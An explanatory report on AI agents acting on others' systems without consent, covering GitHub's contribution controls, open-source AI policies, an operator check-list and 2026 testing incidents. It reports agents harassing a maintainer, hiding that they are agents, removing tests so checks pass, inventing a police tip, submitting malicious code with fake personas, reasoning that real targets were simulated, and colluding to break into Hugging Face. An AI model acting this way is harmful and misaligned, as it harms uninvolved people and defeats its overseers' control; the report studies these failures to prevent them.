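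McClure wanted a checkbox that would keep Copilot out of a repository. Maintainers had tried blocking Copilot's usernames, apparently without effect. They also couldn't reliably tell which issues Copilot had written, so McClure couldn't enforce her own rule against such issues by hand. She warned that she might close her projects to outside issues and pull requests, or move them to another host such as Codeberg. Codeberg has since changed its terms of service to ban contributions generated by language models (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026, *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*).

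GitHub released its first new settings nine months later, and they restricted people rather than Copilot. A maintainer can turn off pull requests entirely, which also hides existing ones (GitHub, *New repository settings for configuring pull request access*, 2026), or let only collaborators, the people with write access to the repository, open new ones. With the second setting, everyone else can still read and comment on pull requests.

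In June GitHub added a milder control that lets maintainers limit how many pull requests a user without write access can have open at once (*Limit open pull requests for users without write access*, 2026). Maintainers can exempt people they trust, and drafts don't count toward the limit. Since August an organisation has been able to set one limit for all its repositories (*Set pull request limits at the organization level*, 2026). On 28 October GitHub added automatic exemptions for users whose accounts are old enough or who have had enough pull requests merged, meaning accepted into the code.

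Maintainers can also allow only collaborators to open issues. GitHub states in *Restrict issue creation to collaborators only* (2026) that the setting covers issues created through Copilot, so McClure can finally block Copilot-written issues from strangers. But it also blocks users who want to report a bug themselves.

None of these settings distinguishes agents from people, so a maintainer who wants human newcomers but not agents has to admit both, refuse both or sort them herself. Visual Studio Magazine's *GitHub Extends Contribution Controls from PRs to Issues* (2026) reports that one critic objected to the controls for this reason and wanted GitHub to detect and block agents' requests instead.

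GitHub could probably build McClure's checkbox, since it knows when someone uses Copilot on its site. A general block on AI would be much harder, because GitHub can't see whether a user or an agent is acting through the user's account. GitHub also sells Copilot, so it has a commercial reason not to make Copilot easy to refuse.

### The agent that attacked a maintainer

The best-known refusal of an agent's code was at matplotlib, a Python charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. Its maintainers require a human in the loop for any new code, and that person must show that they understand the change. In February 2026, an account called crabby-rathbun sent a pull request for an issue labelled "Good first issue", which described a possible small gain in speed (Willison 2026). Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the pull request, which he describes as routine in *An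 AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*.

The matplotlib team had reserved the issue for people. Shambaugh had found the possible improvement himself, and had spent longer describing and measuring it than writing the code would have taken. He did this to give a beginner an easy first task with a useful result. An agent can't tell from the issue's label alone that it should stay away, but matplotlib's policy ruled out an agent working without a human.

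The agent, which called itself MJ Rathbun, responded by publishing a blog post about Shambaugh. It had searched his past contributions for signs of hypocrisy and the internet for personal information. It accused him of prejudice, claimed he felt threatened by AI, and presented invented details as facts. It later apologised, but continued to send pull requests to other projects. Shambaugh estimates that a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent, mostly where someone had linked to its post rather than his.

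Shambaugh didn't know whose agent it was and asked its operator to contact him, which the operator eventually did anonymously. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software for running AI agents on one's own machine. Shambaugh, quoted in Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026), points out that no single company could see everything the agent did, because it had its own accounts and switched between models from several companies. The operator had supervised it very little. The file that defined its personality included the line "Don't stand down", and the operator couldn't say which model had added or changed some of the lines.

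The operator then stopped the agent and deleted the machines it ran on. Outsiders can no longer inspect them, so it is hard to establish how much of the attack the operator had asked for. Shambaugh thinks the danger is much the same either way, because one person with a hundred such agents could harass thousands of people.

Closing the pull request kept the code out of matplotlib. But GitHub's settings cover only a maintainer's own repositories, so they couldn't stop the agent from attacking Shambaugh on its own blog. Shambaugh also had no direct way to reach the agent's operator. He had only an account name, whereas Amazon could write to Perplexity's chief executive.

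### The agent that didn't say what it was

In the same month, Socket, the security company that had published Gooding's article, reported on a GitHub account named Kai Gritun that had opened 103 pull requests across 95 repositories in about two weeks. Several projects had merged its code. Its profile didn't identify it as an AI agent. One maintainer found out because the agent emailed him to offer its help, citing its accepted work.

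GitHub's limit on open pull requests would hardly have affected this account, because the limit applies within one repository or organisation and an agent can spread its work over all of GitHub. Even if all 95 projects had allowed each stranger only one open pull request, the limit could have stopped at most eight of the account's 103 pull requests.

The two cases also show a problem with relying on agents to identify themselves. Shambaugh refused MJ Rathbun's code after recognising it as an AI agent from the description on its website. Kai Gritun's profile did not disclose that it was an agent, and projects accepted some of its code. Those projects may have had no rule against agents and may have been happy with the code, but the different outcomes still give operators a reason not to disclose that an account is run by an agent.

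### What projects' policies require

Popular open-source projects usually have no published rule on AI. In *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*, Hora and Robbes (2026) examined the 1,000 most-starred GitHub repositories that were still active and met a few other conditions. They searched contribution guidelines for terms such as "LLM" and "AI agents", looked for separate AI policy files, and read the matches, finding policies in 118 repositories.

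Of the 118 projects with policies, 60 welcomed AI-assisted contributions, 32 permitted them and 26 discouraged them. Sixty policies required disclosure and 88 required a human in the loop. These projects are some of the largest on GitHub, with a median of 373 contributors, so policies are probably rarer among small libraries like the theatre's.

A tracker called Open Source Says No gives a less permissive impression because it lists only projects that have a policy. By 20 November it listed 221, according to Chiang. Of these, 24 (11%) ban AI-generated contributions, and most of the rest attach conditions. Hora and Robbes counted twice that share of policies as discouraging AI, but the samples differ and "discouraging" covers more than outright bans.

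A ban on AI contributions is the easiest rule to understand. The maintainers of copyparty, a file server, describe it as "human-written software" and ask contributors not to use AI for code. But a ban also covers a careful programmer who used AI for one function, and maintainers can rarely prove that someone broke it. The developers of Godot, a game engine, allow AI for menial tasks such as code completion, and exempt machine translation from their ban on AI-written messages. Without that exemption, the ban could exclude contributors who don't write English well.

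Reviewers know better what to look for when contributors disclose their use of AI. The developers of Electron, a tool for building desktop applications, ask contributors to add an "Assisted-By" line to the record of a change, and promise not to use the line to police contributors. Other projects require disclosure only if AI wrote a "significant" or "substantial" part of a contribution, without defining either term. ClickHouse, a database project, doesn't require disclosure, because its developers consider AI a normal tool like a keyboard.

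Like the theatre, the maintainers behind three quarters of the policies want a human to take responsibility. The maintainers of uv, a tool for installing Python packages, expressly exclude autonomous agents under this rule. Ghostty, a terminal program, requires contributors to be able to explain their changes without help from AI. A reviewer who asks about the code can't tell whether the contributor passed the question to a chatbot, but the rule is still useful because it gives her a reason to close a pull request when nobody answers.

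### Whether agents read and obey the rules

Liu and colleagues tested crawlers by setting up websites that refused them. Researchers don't seem to have run a comparable test with coding agents and contribution policies, so the evidence comes from pull requests that went wrong.

Raskin and colleagues searched 10,000 popular repositories for pull requests that maintainers had labelled or retitled with "slop" (low-quality AI output) or similar terms. After removing false matches, they had 1,786 pull requests from 76 repositories. The first dated from July 2024. The monthly number rose from 62 in January 2026 to 335 in July, though part of the increase may reflect the growing popularity of the word "slop".

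In 13.9% of these cases the author disclosed the use of AI from the start, and in another 1.6% the author admitted it after a maintainer asked. Maintainers cited a breach of the project's AI policy for 141 pull requests and gave no reason for 439. The researchers suggest fatigue as one explanation for the missing reasons, and another is that some maintainers may not want to reward such submissions with a reply.

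These numbers don't measure how often agents obey project policies. An agent that read a policy and stayed away left no pull request to count, and if a user disclosed AI use and sent good code, the maintainer had no reason to label it slop. Not every project requires disclosure, and two repositories supplied about 42% of the sample. Some contributors may also have been inexperienced people who didn't use AI. The study does show that maintainers still have a lot of sorting to do when a project has a written rule.

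The location of a project's rule may matter as much as its content. Nicholas Tindle, an AutoGPT maintainer, told Griffiths (2026) that agents read only the instructions in the folder where they are working, so his project keeps its instructions for coding agents next to the code, in a file called AGENTS.md. A human contributor might see a policy on a separate website that her agent misses. Tindle's experience comes from one project, but adding an AGENTS.md file takes almost no effort.

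### Issues first, invitations and steps for humans

Some projects want to discuss a change before anyone writes it. In February GitHub was considering a setting that would require every pull request to link to an issue. This alone would achieve little, since 66.6% of the pull requests that Raskin and colleagues studied already linked to one. The requirement works better if a maintainer must first assign the issue to the contributor. The security tool Nettacker has a program that checks this and closes a pull request if its issue is assigned to someone else.

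Godot's developers apply a similar rule to large changes. Newcomers, defined as people with three or fewer merged pull requests, need explicit permission to add a feature or substantially reorganise code. They can still earn trust by fixing bugs and improving documentation.

An issue-first rule excludes newcomers if only collaborators can open issues. Agents can write issues too, but a maintainer can usually decline an idea faster than she can review an implementation of it.

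Vouch, a system by Ghostty's creator Mitchell Hashimoto, lets a project keep a list of approved contributors. Someone the project trusts has to vouch for a newcomer before she can take part, and an automated check can close pull requests from anyone else. Projects can also use each other's lists, so a known contributor doesn't have to be vouched for again in each one. But a good programmer who knows nobody has to introduce herself and wait, and a careless maintainer can let strangers into several projects at once.

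Vouching systems, and exemptions for contributors whose work has been accepted before, also reward accounts that patiently build a reputation. Kai Gritun was building one, though its purpose is unclear. Chiang points to xz, a compression tool, where an account that the project already trusted added a backdoor. He concludes that tighter limits on strangers reduce the volume of bad contributions but don't solve the problem of trust. Code from approved contributors therefore still needs review.

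Other projects add a step that an agent can't easily complete alone. Tindle's team uses its contributor licence agreement, which sets out the project's rights to contributed code. A contributor who never signs it may well be an unattended agent. The browser extension Refined GitHub has a bot that asks authors for a screenshot or video showing that they tested their change. An agent that can use a browser could pass both checks, and an agent that signs an agreement raises the same question as one that accepts a website's terms. These steps mostly stop agents whose operators aren't paying attention, which was the problem at matplotlib.

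### Judging the code instead of its author

In its post about Shambaugh, MJ Rathbun argued that maintainers should judge code on its merits, whether a human or an AI wrote it. The post was abusive, but the argument is serious. People who use matplotlib benefit from a faster function whoever wrote it. Maintainers can test code but usually can't verify who produced it, so a rule about authorship most disadvantages people who answer honestly.

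Such a rule can also lead to false accusations. Raskin and colleagues counted 117 pull requests where one of the maintainer's stated reasons was that the work looked AI-generated. Only 4.1% of all the authors in the study protested. Mistakes may have been rare, but a newcomer whom a maintainer wrongly calls a bot may also leave without protesting.

Maintainers reply that they have no time to judge code on its merits, and the matplotlib case supports them. After further discussion, the team decided that the speed gain was too fragile and machine-dependent to be worth having, so they wouldn't have merged the change anyway. Shambaugh could have waited to give that reason instead, but the maintainers had to do more work to discover it, and his rule about humans was meant to save that work.

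Maintainers also remain responsible for code after they accept it. If a change breaks something a year later, they want to find someone who understands it, but the agent's operator may have deleted the agent by then. A beginner's task like the one at matplotlib is meant to teach a new contributor, so having an agent do it defeats the purpose.

The more checking a project can automate, the more it can ignore authorship. Curl comes close to judging the code alone. Nobody there spends time on a pull request until it has passed all 200 automated test jobs, and curl's author says pull requests haven't been a problem. Few small projects have such thorough tests, and projects also need to protect their tests from contributors. Raskin and colleagues describe a pull request that removed the test configuration so that the checks would pass.

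The maintainers' arguments justify refusing unattended agents more clearly than refusing AI-assisted code. A contributor who has discussed the change, tested it and will take responsibility for it has already reduced the reviewer's work. Maintainers who reject her contribution only because she used AI need another reason, such as a principle about how people should make software. They are entitled to refuse for such a reason, since she can still use the code under its licence and publish her own version.

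### A policy for the seat-map library

The theatre accepts an agent's code if a human takes responsibility for it. It could publish this policy:

> 1. Open an issue first, and wait until we assign it to you.
> 2. You may use AI. Tell us which tool you used and what for.
> 3. A person must submit the change, test it and answer our questions. Agents may not submit changes on their own.
> 4. You may have one pull request open at a time until we have merged your first.

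GitHub can enforce the fourth line directly. Enforcing the others requires a short program that runs whenever someone opens a pull request, which the theatre can set up with GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation service.

| Line | Setting that enforces it | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A program closes any pull request whose author isn't assigned to the linked issue | An agent whose user had the issue assigned to her and then stopped paying attention |
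| 2 | A form in the pull request asks about AI, and the program closes it if the answer is blank | A false answer |
| 3 | GitHub blocks merging until the author has signed a contributor agreement and a maintainer has approved the change | An agent that signs and answers convincingly |
| 4 | A limit of one open pull request, with an automatic exemption after one merged | Drafts, and a second account |

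The theatre should put the policy in its contribution guidelines and repeat it in AGENTS.md. The AGENTS.md version should include an instruction that agents can act on, such as "If nobody has assigned this issue to your user, stop and tell her." The theatre doesn't need these rules for an agent whose GitHub App it has installed, because they are meant for strangers.

Suppose a developer's agent notices that colour-blind visitors can't tell free seats from sold ones, and opens a pull request while she is asleep. The program closes it within seconds, with a comment explaining the first line of the policy. In the morning she opens an issue about the colours, and the theatre likes the idea and assigns the issue to her. She checks the agent's new colours and finds that the wheelchair spaces have disappeared. She has the agent fix that, then submits the change with a note about the tool she used.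 The theatre's reviewer has only one pull request to read, and its worst mistake has already been fixed.

If pull requests still arrive faster than the theatre's one reviewer can read them, the theatre can limit them to collaborators for a few weeks. It should leave issues open so that anyone can still report a fault in the seat map.

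## What those who run agents must check before acting

The developer in the seat-map example broke the theatre's policy because her agent opened a pull request before anyone had read the rules. A company whose agent visits thousands of sites a day can make the same mistake on all of them, so it has to build the checks into its software. Melcher and colleagues advise developers to settle questions of access before the agent's first request, because a harmless purpose doesn't protect them from claims over unauthorised access.

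### Seven checks, in order

1. Find out who owns the system. For a repository on GitHub, the people to ask about a code change are its maintainers. If the agent can't establish that a system belongs to its principal, it should assume that it belongs to a stranger.

2. Look for an express refusal. An agent can read robots.txt, a site's terms and a project's AGENTS.md file by itself. But some owners refuse by letter, as Amazon did, and the letter goes to the provider's office. The provider therefore needs a list of these refusals that every copy of its agent consults.

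3. Use the owner's API if it covers the task. Its scopes and error messages tell the agent what the owner allows, which the agent would otherwise have to guess from a web page. Melcher and colleagues suggest that developers who need a site's content for commercial purposes seek a licence instead of scraping it.

4. Compare the action with the permission. An invitation to read a page doesn't cover every form on it.

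5. Identify the agent, with a signed request if possible and otherwise with an honest user agent string.

6. Stop on request. After the error "429 Too Many Requests", an agent may try again later, because the owner has only asked it to slow down. After a block or a notice that names the agent, it shouldn't come back from another address or under another name.

7. Ask a human when the answer is unclear, and ask the right one. Ana can say whether she wants the £60 seats, but only the theatre can say whether its four-ticket limit applies to a school party. If nobody at the theatre answers, the agent can go on reading public pages, but it shouldn't place an order that it can't undo.

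Anthropic's testers got the fourth check wrong in July 2026. They had a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, make up example tasks and carry them out on randomly selected web pages. They told it not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions didn't forbid submitting forms, and the model sent the police an invented tip about an unsolved killing. The police say the tip was flagged as spam and went no further.

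A list of forbidden actions nearly always leaves something out. If the testers had instead listed the permitted actions, such as reading pages and following links, the police form would have been off limits even if nobody had thought of it. The model also did badly, since a person wouldn't normally need to be told not to invent evidence.

### When Ana says yes and the theatre says no

Suppose Ana's agent has charged several customers twice. The theatre has written to the provider, refusing all orders from the agent until the provider fixes the fault. Ana doesn't know this and asks the agent for two seats at a show that will sell out within the hour.

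Before it opens the order form, the agent finds the theatre's letter of refusal on the provider's list. The agent may still read the programme, because the letter covers only orders, but it may not order through the booking API or by any other route. It tells Ana that the theatre has refused it and why, and gives her a link to the two seats it would have chosen, which she can buy herself in a couple of minutes.

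Ana replies that she is busy and tells the agent to buy them anyway. The agent probably could, because she is logged in and the theatre may not be able to tell its clicks from hers. If the agent runs on her computer, the provider may have a defence under the CFAA after the August ruling. But the agent should still decline, because a defence in court isn't the theatre's permission, and most of the risk falls on Ana, who could be charged twice or lose her account.

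The case is harder if Ana is blind and the order form doesn't work with her screen reader. The refusal could then keep her from going to the theatre that evening. She may have a claim against the theatre, because the UK's Equality Act 2010 requires businesses to make reasonable adjustments for disabled customers. The agent should still stop, but it can help her ask the box office for an exception, and the provider can dispute the refusal openly. Sometimes a person has good reason to disregard a refusal, as a journalist investigating prices might. That person should decide deliberately, with advice, and not leave the decision to an agent halfway through a task.

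### Amazon's opt-out for independent shops

Amazon's shopping agent has bought from shops that never agreed to take part. Amazon began testing the feature, called Buy for Me, in April 2025. It shows customers other shops' products in Amazon's app. When a customer orders one, the agent fills in the order form on the shop's website with the customer's details. By November 2025 Amazon offered more than 500,000 products this way, up from about 65,000 at the start.

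Around the new year, small shops complained that Amazon had listed their products without asking. Angie Chua, who runs the California stationery company Bobo Design Studio, told CNBC in January 2026 that she had deliberately stayed off Amazon. She learned of the programme when orders arrived from email addresses ending in "buyforme.amazon". Other owners found listings for products that were out of stock or that they didn't sell. Amazon replied that the programme helped shops reach new customers and used information from their public websites, and that any shop could opt out by email.

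Amazon has a reasonable case for the purchases. A shop with a public order form has invited people to buy, and it receives its normal price. The listings are harder to justify, because no customer asks for them. Amazon decides to display the shop's goods in its own store, and when a listing is wrong, the shop has to deal with the disappointed customer.

An opt-out is a fair substitute for permission if owners hear about it in time, can refuse easily and lose little before they refuse. Amazon made it easy to refuse Buy for Me, but Chua didn't hear about the programme until it had sold her goods. A shop that has never heard of Buy for Me hasn't agreed to it by keeping quiet. Amazon could have written to each shop before listing its goods. If many companies ran such programmes, each with its own email address for refusals, a small shop would have to find and write to all of them.

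Amazon expects outside agents to respect a business's decision about whether to take part. By that standard, Amazon should have asked Chua first. But it does promise to leave when a shop objects, which Perplexity refused to do.

### How security testers obtain permission

A security tester deliberately does what owners normally forbid, so nobody can infer permission from an owner's silence. When a theatre hires a firm to test its defences, the two sign a document that lists the systems to test, the dates, the forbidden techniques and a person to call if something breaks. The theatre can authorise tests of its own website, but only its payment company can consent to tests of that company's computers.

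Written permission may not protect people from arrest if the signer's authority is disputed. In 2019, Iowa's state court administration hired two testers from the security firm Coalfire to try to get into courthouses, and they carried a letter to prove it. The sheriff of Dallas County arrested them, arguing that the courthouse belonged to the county and that the state had no right to authorise a break-in. Prosecutors later dropped the charges, and in January 2026 the county agreed to pay the two men $600,000.

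Security researchers who have not been hired to test a system can look for a vulnerability disclosure policy, in which an organisation states what outsiders may test and how to report a flaw. A 2020 directive requires US federal civilian agencies to publish one. A bug bounty programme also pays for reports. Both usually include a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules, but the promise binds only the organisation that makes it. Since 2022 the US Justice Department has also told federal prosecutors not to bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research, though private companies can still sue.

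These policies commonly forbid tricking staff, reading other people's data and overloading servers. An operator should give its agent those rules and also configure the network so that the agent can connect only to the listed systems, even if it misreads the list in its instructions.

Many tests of AI models involve no outside owner, because the evaluators build a practice network, called a cyber range, and own everything in it. But if they connect the range to the internet, the agent can reach millions of people who haven't agreed to take part.

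### The UK AI Security Institute's July test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, made such a connection in July 2026. It ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations across 10 of these runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

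In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public open-source project and invented people who urged the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, but Mythos 5, like the agent at matplotlib, didn't accept the objection as final, and it was still pressing when the run ended. AISI has found no evidence of resulting harm, but the people who had to examine the code and messages became test subjects without knowing it.

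AISI's own precautions were weak. It had left internet access on so that agents could download tools, and it had switched off the filters that developers use against hacking. It had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people, thinking this unnecessary for models with alignment training. In some runs, an error in the instructions made the intended solution appear forbidden. The activity began on 25 July, but AISI was not monitoring the runs in real time, and general security monitoring caught it only on 28 July.

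AISI then stopped the runs within about an hour. It told GitHub and contacted others who were affected before publishing its report on 4 August. These lapses explain how an agent could reach a stranger, but they don't fully explain why it tried to deceive one, since Mythos 5 also behaved this way in some runs with correct instructions.

### Replaying the attack

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied the model's part in this by replaying the worst run at AISI (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). In long tasks, an agent's software replaces the record of earlier work with a summary written by the model. Just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, the researchers stopped the run and edited this summary.

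The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, then let the model continue for up to 50 turns. A simulator without internet access supplied the responses, so nothing reached a real person. Separately, they asked the model whether continuing would harm someone and whether it was within the scope of the test.

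After about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack was harmful and out of scope. But it still prepared or attempted the attack in all 25 replays that included all 16 additions. Most replays ended without an attack only after the researchers added a section stating "DO NOT ATTACK", and the model still prepared or attempted one in 3 of 25.

So Mythos 5 usually obeyed an explicit prohibition, but didn't infer one from the fact that its target was an uninvolved stranger. This is worrying for owners who have said nothing, such as the maintainer, who couldn't have refused in advance to take part in a test he didn't know about.

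When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for thinking he was simulated. In about half of its answers, it cited his invitation to give feedback or contribute, which is common among open-source developers. In 17%, it argued that he had to be part of the exercise because a genuine exercise would never authorise an attack on an outsider, thereby treating his lack of consent as evidence that it didn't need his consent.

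Every invalid reason that the researchers catalogued was a reason to continue. They suspect "motivated reasoning", in which the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it finish the task, but they lack the information about its training that could confirm this.

### Results for newer models

Järviniemi and colleagues also report a wider test of eight models on 100 simulated hacking challenges. The table gives the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason it gave when it didn't.

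| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

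Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5 might have attacked if attacking had been easier. Opus 4.8 usually ran out of room for its reasoning before the test ended, so its score may be too low.

Anthropic's models improved after Mythos 5, while each newer OpenAI model did worse than the one before. Neither trend is certain. The newer Anthropic models suspected far more often that someone was testing their alignment, and may have behaved well for that reason. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the responses it received were fabricated, so it may have attacked because it thought nobody was there. An operator can't use this to excuse an attack, because Mythos 5 made a similar claim about a real maintainer.

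### Anthropic's assessment

Anthropic studied the same run and published its findings on the same day as AISI. Its *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) reports that the company called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" and had seen no earlier case of a model using this kind of social engineering against real people.

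Anthropic replayed the run from several points. From early points, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays. The share fell to 13% when Anthropic inserted a remark about possible harm to outsiders into the model's earlier reasoning. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped by itself in only 2% of replays, or 5% if the transcript showed that the developers were real. Newer models began the attack in 0% to 13% of replays.

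AISI found that evidence of a real target made no difference, but its replays started when Mythos 5 was about to submit the code and had already settled on its plan. That may explain why AISI's finding differs from the fall from 83% to 13%. Anthropic suggests that the model builds up a kind of "momentum". If so, an agent should establish who owns a system before it makes a plan that depends on attacking it.

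### Telling the people affected

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four earlier cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outsiders' systems during testing. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. This false information makes the models' actions more excusable than they were in AISI's test. The models still had chances to notice the error, and, as Järviniemi and colleagues note, Anthropic found that Mythos 5's reasoning was biased towards treating real targets as simulated.

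The owners of those systems depended on Anthropic to find out and tell them. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four incidents, which dated from January. The company later searched about 481 million transcripts, found nothing as bad or worse, and notified everyone affected. The Philadelphia police waited more than two months to learn who had sent the false tip, and called the delay "unacceptable". An operator that tests agents on the open internet should therefore keep logs detailed enough to identify the people its agents have contacted, and should review those logs within days.

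In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, AISI (2026) concludes that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. It has committed to running such tests without internet access until it has stronger controls. After the false tip, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked.

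### The Hugging Face intrusion

Also in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part. OpenAI called the intrusion a "warning shot". METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated with Redwood Research. It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

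METR's findings about motive and cooperation concern the agents' conduct. OpenAI's containment failed when it let the agents communicate and reach another company's systems. In a properly closed environment, an agent with the same motive could not have attacked an outsider.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. The operator's precautions are therefore central to the case. The CFAA requires intentional access, which would be hard to prove against a company that didn't want its agents to break in, but a company can be careless without intending harm. No court has yet ruled on the allegation.

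By mid-October the European Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers this kind of testing. The exemption makes sense for tests that stay inside the laboratory, but there seems to be little reason for it to protect a test that breaks into another company's computers.
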